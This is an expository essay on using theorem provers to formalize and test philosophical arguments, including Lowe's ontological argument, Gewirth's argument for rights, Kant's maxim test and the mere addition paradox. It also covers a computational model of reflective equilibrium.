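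But the consistency of object theory does not show that abstract objects exist. Kirchner's model represents Holmes as a set of functions, which few people who believe in fictional characters think he is. Like the pebble that satisfied Scott's axioms, the model shows only that the axioms are consistent. A philosopher who thinks that only concrete things exist can accept every line of the Isabelle files and regard object theory as a coherent fiction. David Hilbert held that in mathematics consistent axioms are enough for existence. Someone who extends his view to metaphysics can conclude from the proof that abstract objects exist, but that extension is a philosophical claim that the proof does not support.

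The proof also applies only to the axioms in the October 13, 2021 version of the *Principia*, which the thesis follows. Zalta has kept revising the text, and any later change to the axioms needs to be rechecked.

The implementation covers abstract individuals but not the abstract relations in Zalta's full theory, which he uses to treat whole mathematical theories, such as set theory, as abstract objects. In his 2024 summary, Kirchner lists implementing the full theory as an unsolved problem. The full theory may be stronger than standard set theory, which is itself stronger than HOL. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that of a stronger one. A sound implementation would therefore probably need a host logic with stronger axioms than HOL's, which a metaphysician would also have to trust.

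## Turning prose into formulas, with cases from ethics and metaphysics

Zalta writes object theory in symbols, so Kirchner knew which formulas to enter into Isabelle. Most philosophers write prose, so someone has to decide which formulas express it. If each sentence of the argument about free acts gets a single letter, the argument becomes "p, q, r, therefore s", which is invalid. It is valid when written with the predicates D, R and U, but invalid again if the two senses of "random" get separate letters. The programs give the right answer for all three versions, but they cannot determine which one correctly represents the original argument. They will also verify any argument if the user adds the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion".

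### What makes a formalization adequate

*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) adopts two tests for formulas proposed by the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. Both concern the other arguments in which a sentence could occur. By the principle of reliability, a formula is adequate only if the arguments it makes valid are ones that people find correct on reflection. By the principle of ambitiousness, a formula is better the more of these correct arguments it makes valid. A single letter for a whole sentence is reliable but unambitious, because it makes hardly any arguments valid. Using R for both senses of "random" is more ambitious, but it also makes incorrect arguments valid. Peregrin and Svoboda also prefer formulas that are simple and stay close to the sentence's grammar.

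Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add a principle of charity from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that interpreters should maximize agreement with the people they interpret. They take this to mean that a formalization should make an argument's conclusion follow from its premises, and they discard those that don't. The premises should also be consistent, and each should be needed for the conclusion without assuming it. A formalization should fit the rest of the text too. For example, if an author offers one argument as an attack on another, their formulas should conflict.

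Nobody can apply these tests to one sentence at a time, because an argument's validity depends on the formulas for all its sentences. Peregrin and Svoboda therefore describe formalization as a process of mutual adjustment that aims at reflective equilibrium, and the philosopher Georg Brun takes a similar view. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller turned the idea into a procedure they call **computational hermeneutics**, after the old name for the theory of interpretation. It is a loop:

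1. Write out the argument in prose. Decide which sentences should be true, which should follow from which, and which unwanted conclusions should not follow.
2. Choose a logic.
3. Formalize the sentences, then use provers and a model finder to test for validity and consistency.
4. If a test fails, revise a formula, supply a missing premise or change the logic, and repeat. Stop when further rounds bring no significant improvement.

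People make most of the decisions in step 1 and think up the missing premises in step 4. They also write the first formulas, though language models can now attempt this. The computer mainly speeds up the testing. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller estimate that even a simple argument needs several hundred tests, which would take weeks or months on paper.

### Seven versions of Lowe's argument

In *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller applied the loop to an ontological argument by the metaphysician E. J. Lowe. Lowe counts something as concrete if it exists in time, and as abstract if it exists in neither space nor time. His premises are roughly these:

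- P1: By definition, God is both necessary and concrete.
- P2: There are abstract beings that exist necessarily. (Numbers are his example.)
- P3: All abstract beings are dependent.
- P4: Whatever is dependent owes its existence to something independent.
- P5: A contingent being cannot explain why a necessary one exists.
- P6: Something must explain the existence of any dependent being.
- P7: No dependent being can explain its own existence.
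- P8: Only the beings on which a dependent being depends can explain its existence.

Lowe concludes that a necessary concrete being exists. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller went through seven versions:

| Version | Main change | Extra assumptions in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Necessary" means existing at every accessible world, and "abstract" means "not concrete". | No proof: Nitpick finds a countermodel, even in S5. |
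| 2 | Version 1 with new premises. | Abstract things are necessarily abstract; whatever is concrete exists; accessibility is symmetric. |
| 3 | P6 to P8 disappear. | One thing explains another exactly when the other depends on it; accessibility is reflexive. |
| 4 | P5 disappears too. | If x depends on y, then necessarily x exists only if y does. |
| 5 | "Necessary" is an undefined predicate, and no modal operators remain. | Explanation is the inverse of dependence. |
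| 6 | God is "necessarily concrete". A necessary being is necessarily abstract or necessarily concrete. | Explanation is the inverse of dependence; accessibility is reflexive. |
| 7 | A necessary being is necessarily either abstract or concrete. | Explanation is the inverse of dependence; abstract things are necessarily abstract; accessibility is symmetric. |

Version 2 shows how the loop works. In Nitpick's countermodel to version 1, some necessary beings were abstract at one world and concrete at another. Numbers cannot become concrete, so the researchers added the premise that abstract things are necessarily abstract. The next countermodel contained concrete things at worlds where they did not exist. The researchers ruled this out too. Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes problems to several provers, then found a proof.

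The new premises imply that every concrete thing is God, which is far more than Lowe wanted. Suppose a table is concrete here but does not exist at some accessible world v. Whatever is concrete exists, so the table is not concrete at v. In this version "abstract" just means "not concrete", so the table is necessarily abstract at v. Accessibility is symmetric, so our world is accessible from v and the table is abstract here too, which contradicts the supposition. Every concrete thing therefore exists necessarily, which by P1 makes it God. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had checked that the premises do not make everything exist necessarily and do not cause modal collapse, but neither check covers concrete things in particular.

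The repair also depended on which countermodel Nitpick happened to return. In another countermodel to version 1, two numbers explain each other's existence. Both depend on a concrete being, but a different one at each world. Someone who had seen this model first would probably have added a premise against circular explanation.

Version 3 has a clearer proof. Some necessary abstract being, say a number, depends on an independent being, which must be concrete because all abstract beings are dependent. This concrete being therefore explains the number, so by P5 it is not contingent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think this version may be the closest to Lowe's own. But Lowe wrote that explanation is "not simply the inverse of existential dependence". In his view, if x depends on y, then x cannot exist without y, but y need not explain why x exists. The proof infers explanation from dependence, a step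 Lowe rejected, so reading the argument charitably here conflicts with representing his view faithfully.

Version 4 avoids the notion of explanation by using a definition of dependence that Lowe had offered only as an illustration. On this definition, a number that exists necessarily cannot exist without the concrete being it depends on, so that being exists necessarily too. The argument requires the number to depend on one particular being. If numbers need only some mind, different minds could support them in different possible worlds. Every world would then contain a concrete being, but perhaps no single being would exist in all of them.

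Version 5 casts doubt on Lowe's claim that his argument is a modal one, since the conclusion now follows from P2 to P5 in first-order logic. In versions 6 and 7, the researchers admit that they are improving the argument and no longer interpreting it. Version 7 avoids the problem with tables by making "abstract" and "concrete" separate predicates, so a table can be neither at a world where it does not exist. Nitpick showed that the premises of version 7 are consistent, but with an odd model in which no world is accessible from any other and the only object is trivially both necessarily abstract and necessarily concrete. A more sensible model also exists, with one world accessible from itself, one number, and one concrete being that explains the number.

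Anyone can rerun all seven versions from the Isabelle source, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's *Computer-assisted Reconstruction and Assessment of E. J. Lowe's Modal Ontological Argument*.

### A logic for obligations

Ethical arguments need a logic of "ought". In the simplest one, standard deontic logic, □ means "it ought to be that", and obligations cannot conflict. This logic has trouble with duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. Suppose Ben ought to repay a loan today. It ought to be that if he repays it, he does not apologize for being late. If he doesn't repay it, he ought to apologize. He doesn't repay it. The first two sentences imply that he ought not to apologize, and the last two imply that he ought to. The logic therefore treats this ordinary situation as contradictory.

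Dyadic deontic logics therefore take conditional obligation as basic and write O(ψ | φ) for "given φ, it ought to be that ψ". *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) encoded one such logic, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in Isabelle. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) ran it alongside standard deontic logic and showed how differently the two behave once someone violates a duty. This work grew into LogiKEy, a framework that Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre describe in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). LogiKEy keeps the logic, the ethical theory and the application in separate layers, so a user can replace one and rerun the rest.

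### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that all agents must accept that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. As an agent, I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods. I must therefore claim a right to them. My only ground for the claim is that I am an agent, so I must grant every other agent the same right.

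Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalized this in Carmo and Jones's logic. Because Gewirth argues from the standpoint of an "I", they added David Kaplan's treatment of such words, in which a sentence is true or false relative to a context that supplies a speaker and a world. A sentence true in every context counts as true a priori. Their main premises are:

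1. If someone acts for a purpose, the purpose is good for that person.
2. If a purpose is good for someone who needs a certain thing to achieve it, having that thing is also good for them.
3. Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, and it is possible to have them and possible to lack them.
4. For every possible state of affairs φ and person a, O(φ | φ is a priori good for a).
5. If φ ought to be the case, it ought to be possible for φ to be the case.
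6. Somebody interferes with φ exactly when φ is impossible.

A person has a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with their having it. The proof starts from "my freedom and well-being are good for me" and derives first that they ought to be the case, then that they ought to be possible, and finally that it ought to be that nobody interferes with them. Since "I" could be anyone, the result applies to every agent. Isabelle checks the proof in under a second, and Nitpick found a model of the premises with a single individual.

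Gewirth did not state premises 4 and 6, and premise 5 amends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". These premises are substantial, although the LogiKEy paper calls such problems in the argument minor. Premise 6, for example, implies that an illness that makes my freedom impossible counts as somebody's interference.

Premise 4 is worse because it implies that every possible state of affairs is a priori good for everyone. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(ψ | φ) is true only if φ and ψ can be true together. Whether something is good a priori does not vary between worlds, so if it can be good a priori, it is. By premise 3, it is possible for me to lack freedom and well-being, so lacking them is good for me. The steps that prove that I ought to have them then also prove that I ought to lack them. The logic allows this conflict, so the premises remain consistent. The proof also works without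 Gewirth's starting point, that I act for a purpose.

An easy repair is to replace premise 4 with an ordinary conditional: if φ is a priori good for someone, and could be true or false, then φ ought to be the case. The conclusion still follows, given the study's premise that agents are agents a priori. The proof now depends on my acting for a purpose, and the unwelcome result no longer follows.

An egoist will still reject the new premise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation in premise 4 as instrumental, which suggests that I ought to pursue what my own purposes require. But a right involves an "ought" that binds other people. If each "ought" has its own symbol, the proof establishes only that my purposes require others not to interfere. As with "random", using one symbol for both senses hides the ambiguity.

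### Testing a maxim

Kant's formula of universal law tells people to act only on maxims, or principles of action, that they could will everyone to follow. Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) implements this test in Isabelle on top of a dyadic deontic logic. Kant's own example of a false promise shows what a user of such a system has to supply. The maxim is: when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay it. The test runs:

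1. Suppose that everyone who needs money makes such a promise.
2. Then lenders stop believing promises to repay.
3. If lenders do not believe them, nobody can get money by making one.
4. So I could not achieve my purpose if everyone followed my maxim, and the maxim fails.

A prover can check the steps easily, but the user has to supply the claims about lenders in lines 2 and 3 and decide how to describe the maxim. If the maxim applies only to people who need money on the day their house burns down, too few people would act on it for lenders to lose their trust, so the maxim passes. The verdict on the same act can therefore depend on the formula chosen for its maxim. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) proposes another logic for Kant's formula.

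### What "better than" means in the mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. One step towards it is the mere addition paradox, which compares three populations. Everyone in A is very happy. A⁺ contains the same people plus others who are less happy but have lives worth living. B is as large as A⁺ and everyone in it is equally well off, slightly above the average in A⁺ but below the level in A. Three judgments seem plausible:

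- A is better than B.
- A⁺ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is better than A⁺, since it has a higher average and more equality.

They conflict if "better than" is transitive, and some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have therefore given up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, looked for a less drastic response. They rank possible worlds by goodness and define "better than" for populations in terms of obligation. B is better than A⁺ if, given that one of them exists, B is permitted and A⁺ is forbidden. Something is permitted if it is true at at least one of the best available worlds, and forbidden if it is true at none of them.

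"Best" has two common meanings. A world is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. The two differ when some worlds are incomparable. Isabelle's tools, with one proof by hand, gave these results for the three judgments together:

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Best = optimal | Best = maximal |
|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent |
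| "At least as good as" is transitive | inconsistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order: small differences may not register, so "equally good" need not be transitive | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitivity: only "better than" must be transitive | consistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| Acyclicity: no circle of worlds, each better than the next | consistent | consistent |

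Parent and Benzmüller conclude that one can weaken transitivity to quasi-transitivity or acyclicity without abandoning it. They say this holds whichever meaning of "best" one chooses, but their results show that quasi-transitivity fails for maximal worlds unless there are infinitely many.

Quasi-transitivity is less helpful than the table suggests, even for optimal worlds. Suppose each population exists at exactly one world. The A-world is better than the B-world, which is better than the A⁺-world. By quasi-transitivity the A-world is better than the A⁺-world, which contradicts the second judgment. A consistent finite model therefore needs more than one world for at least one population, and some of the worlds must be incomparable. One such model has two B-worlds, one exactly as good as the only A⁺-world and the other incomparable with it. B then counts as better than A⁺ although neither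 B-world is better than the A⁺-world, which is not what people mean when they prefer B for its higher average.

With one world per population, "better than" can still be acyclic, meaning that the populations don't form a circle in which each is better than the next. The A-world is better than the B-world, the B-world is better than the A⁺-world, and the A-world and the A⁺-world are equally good. This gives up the transitivity of "better than", as Temkin proposed, because transitivity would make the A-world better than the A⁺-world.

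The provers established the inconsistency for models of up to seven worlds but timed out on larger ones. Parent and Benzmüller then proved by hand that, if "best" means maximal and the ranking is quasi-transitive, the three judgments require an endless series of better and better B-worlds. They consider this way of avoiding the inconsistency questionable because, once endless series are allowed, a set of alternatives may have no best member, and then everything is trivially obligatory.

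### Who does the philosophy?

In all these cases people chose the formulas, thought of the missing premises and decided when to stop. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not claim that their last version of Lowe's argument is the best one, only that it is the one they reached. Charity also biases the loop, which discards every formalization on which the argument fails. The loop therefore tends to turn an author's mistakes into unstated premises, and it cannot by itself show that the author reasoned badly.

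Defenders of the method can reply that each choice is now on record and that anyone can vary it, and the cases support them. Parent and Benzmüller changed one condition at a time and could see which changes restored consistency. The faults in version 2 of Lowe's argument and in premise 4 of Gewirth's follow from the published definitions, so a reader can find them without knowing what the researchers had in mind. A commentary in prose would rarely be precise enough for anyone to prove that it has an absurd consequence, such as that every table is divine.

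But Isabelle and Nitpick detected neither fault, because the proofs were correct and the premises consistent. Both faults violate Peregrin and Svoboda's principle of reliability. Version 2 makes it valid to argue that a table is concrete and therefore exists necessarily. The premises for Gewirth's argument make it valid to argue that I could lose my freedom and well-being and therefore ought to lose them. Researchers can guard against this by listing bad inferences in advance and using Nitpick to look for a countermodel to each, but somebody still has to think of the inferences to list. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked a few this way, such as modal collapse, and their first step allows for more.

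## Reflective equilibrium as an algorithm

Peregrin and Svoboda test formulas against judgments, rejecting a formula if it makes valid an argument that people find incorrect. Many philosophers judge premises in much the same way. They start with what they already believe about a topic, look for principles that account for it, and revise both until they fit. Nelson Goodman described this procedure in 1954 to explain what justifies rules of inference. People change a rule if it allows an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium (RE).

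According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls started only from considered judgments, which people make with confidence when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium (RE) from wide RE. In narrow RE, people look for principles that match their initial judgments and correct those judgments only slightly. In wide RE, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about other subjects, and they may have to give up any of their judgments.

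The gambler's fallacy shows why the difference between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium (RE) matters. Suppose a man believes after a run of reds at roulette that black is due, and accepts a general rule that supports this inference. His rule and his inferences match, so he is in narrow equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that wide RE brings in probability theory, which gives him a reason to abandon both the rule and the inferences if he is justified in accepting the theory.

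Critics such as Joseph Raz and Peter Singer object that wide RE is empty because it only tells people to consider every reason and settle conflicts as seems best to them, and nobody recommends doing anything else. Defenders reply that the method rules out treating any judgment as justified in advance. This is true, but it doesn't settle how many judgments to give up for a simpler principle. Whether RE amounts to a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices", as Richard Brandt complained, depends on that trade-off. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) argue that many such debates have been inconclusive because descriptions of the method are vague.

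### Coherence without a theory

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, make "fit" precise by treating it as a problem of choosing which elements to accept together. In ethics, the elements are principles and judgments. Two elements that support each other have a positive constraint between them, which a person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two elements that conflict have a negative constraint, which a person satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent view is the division into accepted and rejected elements that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

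Suppose that principles e₁ and e₂ conflict, that e₁ supports the judgments e₃ and e₄, and that e₂ supports only e₄. Accepting everything except e₂ satisfies three of these four constraints, and no choice of what to accept and reject satisfies all four.

For n elements there are 2ⁿ divisions. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that there is probably no efficient method that works for every case. They therefore approximate it with a network that has one unit for each element. Every unit has an activation a between −1 and 1, which starts at 0.01, and the program updates all units at once:

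```
net_j     =  Σ_i  w_ij · a_i(t)
a_j(t+1)  =  0.95 · a_j(t) + net_j · (1 − a_j(t))    if net_j > 0
a_j(t+1)  =  0.95 · a_j(t) + net_j · (a_j(t) + 1)    otherwise
```

The weight w_ij is positive if i and j support each other and negative if they conflict. An active unit therefore raises the activation of the units it supports and lowers that of the units it conflicts with. Once the activations stop changing, the program accepts the elements whose activation is above zero. A network may not settle, or may settle on a division that isn't the best. In tests on cases from the history of science and the law, some with more than 150 propositions, the networks always settled in fewer than 200 rounds.

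Under this definition, swapping the accepted and rejected elements leaves the same constraints satisfied. For example, someone who accepts e₂ and rejects the other three elements satisfies the same three constraints as before. Thagard's programs therefore have to favour some elements from the start, such as reports of observations. The model also leaves out much of what Goodman and Rawls described. It treats principles and judgments as elements of the same kind, so it has no separate theory whose principles one could count, and it doesn't record which judgments the person started with. Its constraints connect only two elements at a time, but a principle often needs further premises before it implies anything about a case.

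### Sentences, arguments and scores

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, keep judgments and principles apart. They represent a topic by a pool of sentences that contains the negation of each of its members, so it consists of N pairs. They also specify which arguments from premises in the pool to conclusions in the pool are valid. One of their examples concerns trolley cases, in which someone can save several people at the cost of one:

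1. Sacrificing the one person is wrong in at least some trolley cases.
2. In no trolley case can anyone save both the one person and the group.
3. So people are not always obliged to save as many lives as they can.

The pool and its arguments form what Gregor Betz calls a **dialectical structure**, which stays fixed during a run. The program ignores the internal structure of each sentence and uses only the information about which sentences follow from which.

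An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can contradict each other in less obvious ways, as when she accepts lines 1 and 2 above and denies line 3. Her *theory* is also a set of sentences from the pool, called principles, and it must be fully consistent. Any sentence can be a principle, however specific. The theory's *content* is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves. An agent doesn't have to be committed to her own theory, although the scoring gives her a reason to be.

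The model scores the agent's state in three respects, each with the function G(x) = 1 − x². A perfect result therefore scores 1, the first small fault lowers the score only a little, and each further fault lowers it more than the last.

**Account** measures how well the theory T fits the commitments C:

Account(C, T) = G(D / N)

D is the sum of three kinds of penalty: 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts, 1 for each commitment that it neither implies nor contradicts, and 0.3 for each sentence that it implies but on which the agent has no commitment.

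**Systematicity** rewards theories that derive much from few principles. With |T| for the number of principles and |T̄| for the number of sentences in the content:

Systematicity(T) = G((|T| − 1) / |T̄|)

An empty theory scores 0.

**Faithfulness** compares the current commitments with the initial ones, C₀:

Faithfulness(C | C₀) = G(E / N)

E is the number of initial commitments that the agent now denies or no longer holds. New commitments cost nothing here.

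The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z = αA · Account + αS · Systematicity + αF · Faithfulness

The three weights are not negative and add up to 1.

A run starts with the initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. The agent then alternates between two kinds of revision:

- Keeping her commitments fixed, she adopts the consistent theory that gives the highest Z.
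- Keeping her theory fixed, she adopts the set of commitments that gives the highest Z.

If her current theory or set of commitments is among the best options, she keeps it. Otherwise she picks one of the best at random. She stops when a round of both revisions changes nothing.

The state where she stops may not be ideal, and Beisbart and colleagues define the ideal separately. A **global optimum** is a state with the highest possible Z, given the initial commitments. An **RE state** is a global optimum in which the theory and the commitments are consistent with each other. In a **full RE state**, the commitments are also exactly the content of the theory.

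### Seven sentences about killing and saving

The paper's main example has seven sentences and their negations. s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and ¬s₆, while s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and ¬s₄. Beisbart and colleagues leave the letters uninterpreted, but this reading fits the implications:

| Sentence | A possible reading |
|---|---|
| s₁ | One may do whatever saves the most lives. |
| s₂ | One may kill as a side effect of saving more people, but never as a means. |
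| s₃ | One may break a promise to save the most lives. |
| s₄ | One may push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people. |
| s₅ | One may divert a trolley towards one person to save five. |
| s₆ | It is wrong to kill someone for his organs to save five people. |
| s₇ | It is wrong to kill a rich uncle for his money. |

Since s₁ and s₂ contradict each other, each implies that the other is false, so each has a content of six sentences when taken as a theory. s₁ implies nothing about the uncle, and s₂ implies nothing about promises. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

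In case B the agent starts with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅. These commitments are contradictory, because s₂ forbids pushing the stranger and s₄ allows it. She first looks for a theory. With s₁ as the only principle, she incurs a penalty of 1 because the theory contradicts s₂, and 0.3 each for s₁ and ¬s₆, on which she has no view yet. D is therefore 1.6, and since a single principle has a systematicity of 1:

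Z = 0.35 × (1 − (1.6/7)²) + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.9817

With s₂ as the only principle, D is 2.9 and Z is 0.9399, so she adopts s₁. She then reconsiders her commitments. If she keeps s₂, one commitment contradicts her theory, and Z is at most 0.9929. If she denies s₂ and accepts the rest of the theory's content, the fit is perfect and she has given up one initial commitment:

Z = 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × (1 − (1/7)²) ≈ 0.9980

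She therefore gives up s₂, and the contradiction disappears. The result is a full RE state.

Beisbart and colleagues count this as a success, and consistency is an improvement. But on the trolley reading, the agent now accepts that killing someone for his organs is not wrong. She had no initial view on this, so accepting it did not reduce faithfulness, and it improved the fit with her theory. Many philosophers would take this consequence as a reason to reject s₁, but the agent can't unless the opposite judgment was among her commitments.

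The contradiction disappears only because account outweighs faithfulness. With the two weights swapped, keeping s₂ carries a smaller penalty than denying it, so the agent remains committed to both s₂ and s₄. Her final state is then a global optimum but not an RE state, because s₂ contradicts her theory.

### A tie, and a belief that disappears

In case C the agent starts with s₃ to s₇. These are consistent, but neither s₁ nor s₂ implies them all. The run takes six steps, and the formulas give these scores:

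| Step | What she adopts | Z | An alternative and its Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory: s₂ and s₃ | 0.9705 | s₂ alone: 0.9517 |
| 2 | Commitments: ¬s₁, s₂, s₃, ¬s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.9867 | the same, but with s₄: 0.9816 |
| 3 | Theory: s₂ alone | 0.9908 | s₂ and s₃: 0.9867 |
| 4 | Commitments: as before, but without s₃ | 0.9918 | keeping s₃: 0.9908 |
| 5 | Theory unchanged | 0.9918 | |
| 6 | Commitments unchanged | 0.9918 | |

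She makes s₃ a principle in step 1 and removes it from the theory in step 3. The gain in systematicity from removing it is the same both times, about 0.011 after weighting, but the loss from worse fit differs because G squares its argument. In step 1 the theory already fits badly, and removing s₃ would raise the penalty D from 1.6 to 2.6, a weighted loss of 0.030. By step 3 the fit is perfect, and removing s₃ raises D from 0 to 1, a weighted loss of 0.007.

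In step 1, the theory consisting of s₁ and s₇ has the same score as the one consisting of s₂ and s₃, so the agent chooses at random. If she picks s₁ and s₇, she ends with s₁ as her only principle. She then approves of killing for organs and no longer has a view on killing rich uncles. Both end states are global optima and full RE states.

In the run shown in the table, she loses the belief that one may break a promise to save lives, although nothing she accepts counts against it. She drops it because her theory doesn't cover promises, and the account measure penalizes a commitment that the theory doesn't cover as heavily as one that it contradicts. Beisbart and colleagues find it plausible that isolated commitments tend to disappear. That seems reasonable when the commitments are bare letters, but ordinary people don't stop condemning murder for money because their favourite principle doesn't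 cover it.

The decision in step 4 is also close. If faithfulness weighed 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the agent would keep s₃. Her final state would still be a global optimum and an RE state, but not a full RE state, because her theory does not imply s₃.

### What the authors proved and simulated

Beisbart and colleagues prove that revision never lowers the score Z. At each step, the current theory or set of commitments is among the options, so the best option is at least as good. The agent changes something only if this raises Z, so she can never return to an earlier state. With seven pairs of sentences there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments and fewer theories, so she must eventually stop. The same reasoning holds for any finite pool of sentences.

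They also claim that every global optimum is the end point of some run. Their proof starts the agent with the commitments she has at the optimum. This works for full RE states, but not for the variant of case C in which she keeps s₃. If she started with the final commitments of that variant, she would drop s₃, because giving up one initial commitment is penalized only a third as much as giving up a second. A run from the original commitments of case C reaches the state, so the example shows a gap in the proof but doesn't refute the claim.

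These results don't show how good the end points are, so Beisbart and colleagues ran two samples of 500 simulations, both using the seven sentences and their implications.

| What varied at random | End points that were global optima | Share of those that were full RE states |
|---|---|---|
| Initial commitments | 95% | 75% |
| Weights, with the initial commitments of the four cases | 88% | 65% |

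About 71% of all runs in the first sample therefore ended in a full RE state, and about 57% in the second. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, DebateLab@KIT's summary of its own research, calls this an "instrumental justification" of the method. The simulations support the claim that alternating revisions are a good way to maximize Z, at least for one small structure. They don't show that a high Z makes beliefs better justified, which depends on whether the formulas measure the right things.

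A run can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose the agent is committed only to s₃ and s₅, that one may break promises and divert trolleys to save lives. s₁ implies both, and adopting it with all its consequences would give her a perfect score of 1. But when she chooses her first theory, s₁ has four consequences on which she has no view yet. With a penalty weight of 0.3 each, they lower the score more than leaving one of her two commitments unexplained would. So she adopts either s₃ or s₅ alone as her theory (Z ≈ 0.9929, against 0.9897 for s₁). She then drops the other commitment and stops at 0.9980, with a theory that is a single belief and implies nothing else.

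The formula gives this theory the maximum systematicity score of 1, as it does any theory with a single principle, however little follows from it. Beisbart and Brun later warned that RE would be trivial if people could declare some of their existing commitments to be their theory. They rely on demands such as systematicity to prevent this, but the formula doesn't prevent it here.

### Who sets the weights

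Everyone who uses RE has to trade off simplicity, fit and respect for initial judgments, but the informal literature rarely discusses how. The model requires a numerical weight for each. Brandt's complaint about prejudice then becomes a question of how large αF, the weight on respect for initial judgments, is relative to the other weights, which researchers have since examined in simulations.

Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways of choosing the weights. Defenders of RE could look for weights that produce the results they expect from the method, and declare these weights part of it. They would then be applying RE to itself, with the results as judgments and the weights as principles. This is legitimate, but the plausibility of the results would no longer be independent evidence for the method. The weights could also depend on the topic, or each agent could choose her own. If agents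 choose freely, the model can describe many more changes of mind, but it gives hardly any advice, which was the original complaint.

In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun write that the right trade-offs depend on the purpose of an inquiry, and that people often find out how much precision they will give up for simplicity only while revising their views. The model leaves out this part of the process because it fixes the weights before the first step.

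The exact weights matter less if many combinations of them give the same result. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several combinations of weights yield the same global optima for given initial commitments, so does every weighted average of those combinations. Checking the corners of a region of weights is therefore enough to check the whole region. They report that their chosen weights lie inside a region where the four example runs give the same results, apart from the random choice in case C. The variant with faithfulness at 0.12 shows that the edge of this region is close in one direction.

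Like the three weights, the penalty of 0.3 for consequences on which the agent has no view is a number someone had to choose. If it were 0.2, the agent who starts with s₃ and s₅ would adopt s₁ at once and reach a score of 1. The paper explains that there should be such a penalty to encourage agents to accept what follows from their theory, but it does not defend the value of 0.3.

### Who supplies the arguments

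The modeller has already listed the principles and what they imply, so the program doesn't have to interpret text or generate principles. Turning prose into formulas, which was the hard part of the work on Lowe and Gewirth, happens here before the run starts. An agent in case C might need a principle that allows people to push the stranger but forbids them to take organs, but it cannot invent one if the pool doesn't contain it.

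The modeller's choice of sentences also affects how simple a theory looks. Suppose the pool for case C contained one more sentence, "s₂ and s₃". The agent could then replace two principles with one and get the maximum score for systematicity without losing s₃. Beisbart and colleagues note that a pool need not contain such conjunctions, and suggest excluding complicated principles. This rule is sensible, but it requires a person to judge which sentences are simple before the program can measure simplicity.

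As it stands, the model represents narrow RE, because it contains no background theories. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one can add them by counting an argument as valid if it is valid given those theories. The man at the roulette wheel would then face an argument from probability theory against his rule. But he could not respond by doubting probability theory, because arguments in the model cannot be revised, whereas the informal method leaves everything open to revision.

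The model also treats all commitments as equally firm. In case B, the agent gives up s₂ even if it is the sentence she is most sure of. This omission matters because Goodman's description depends on what people are *unwilling* to give up. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add weights for individual commitments but left them out to limit the number of free parameters.

### Whether the process or the end state justifies

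Philosophers usually describe RE both as a state and as a procedure for reaching it, without saying which of the two justifies a belief. In the model, an agent can follow the procedure without reaching the state. The agent who started with s₃ and s₅ followed every rule and stopped where the rules required, although a better state was available.

If following the procedure justifies her, she is justified in having dropped a belief that nothing counted against, even though which of the two she dropped was a matter of chance. This is hard to accept. Beisbart and colleagues lean towards the view that the end state justifies and that the rules are only a means of reaching it. On this view the agent is not justified, but she cannot notice this, because changing only her theory or only her commitments would not raise her score, and she would have to change both at once.

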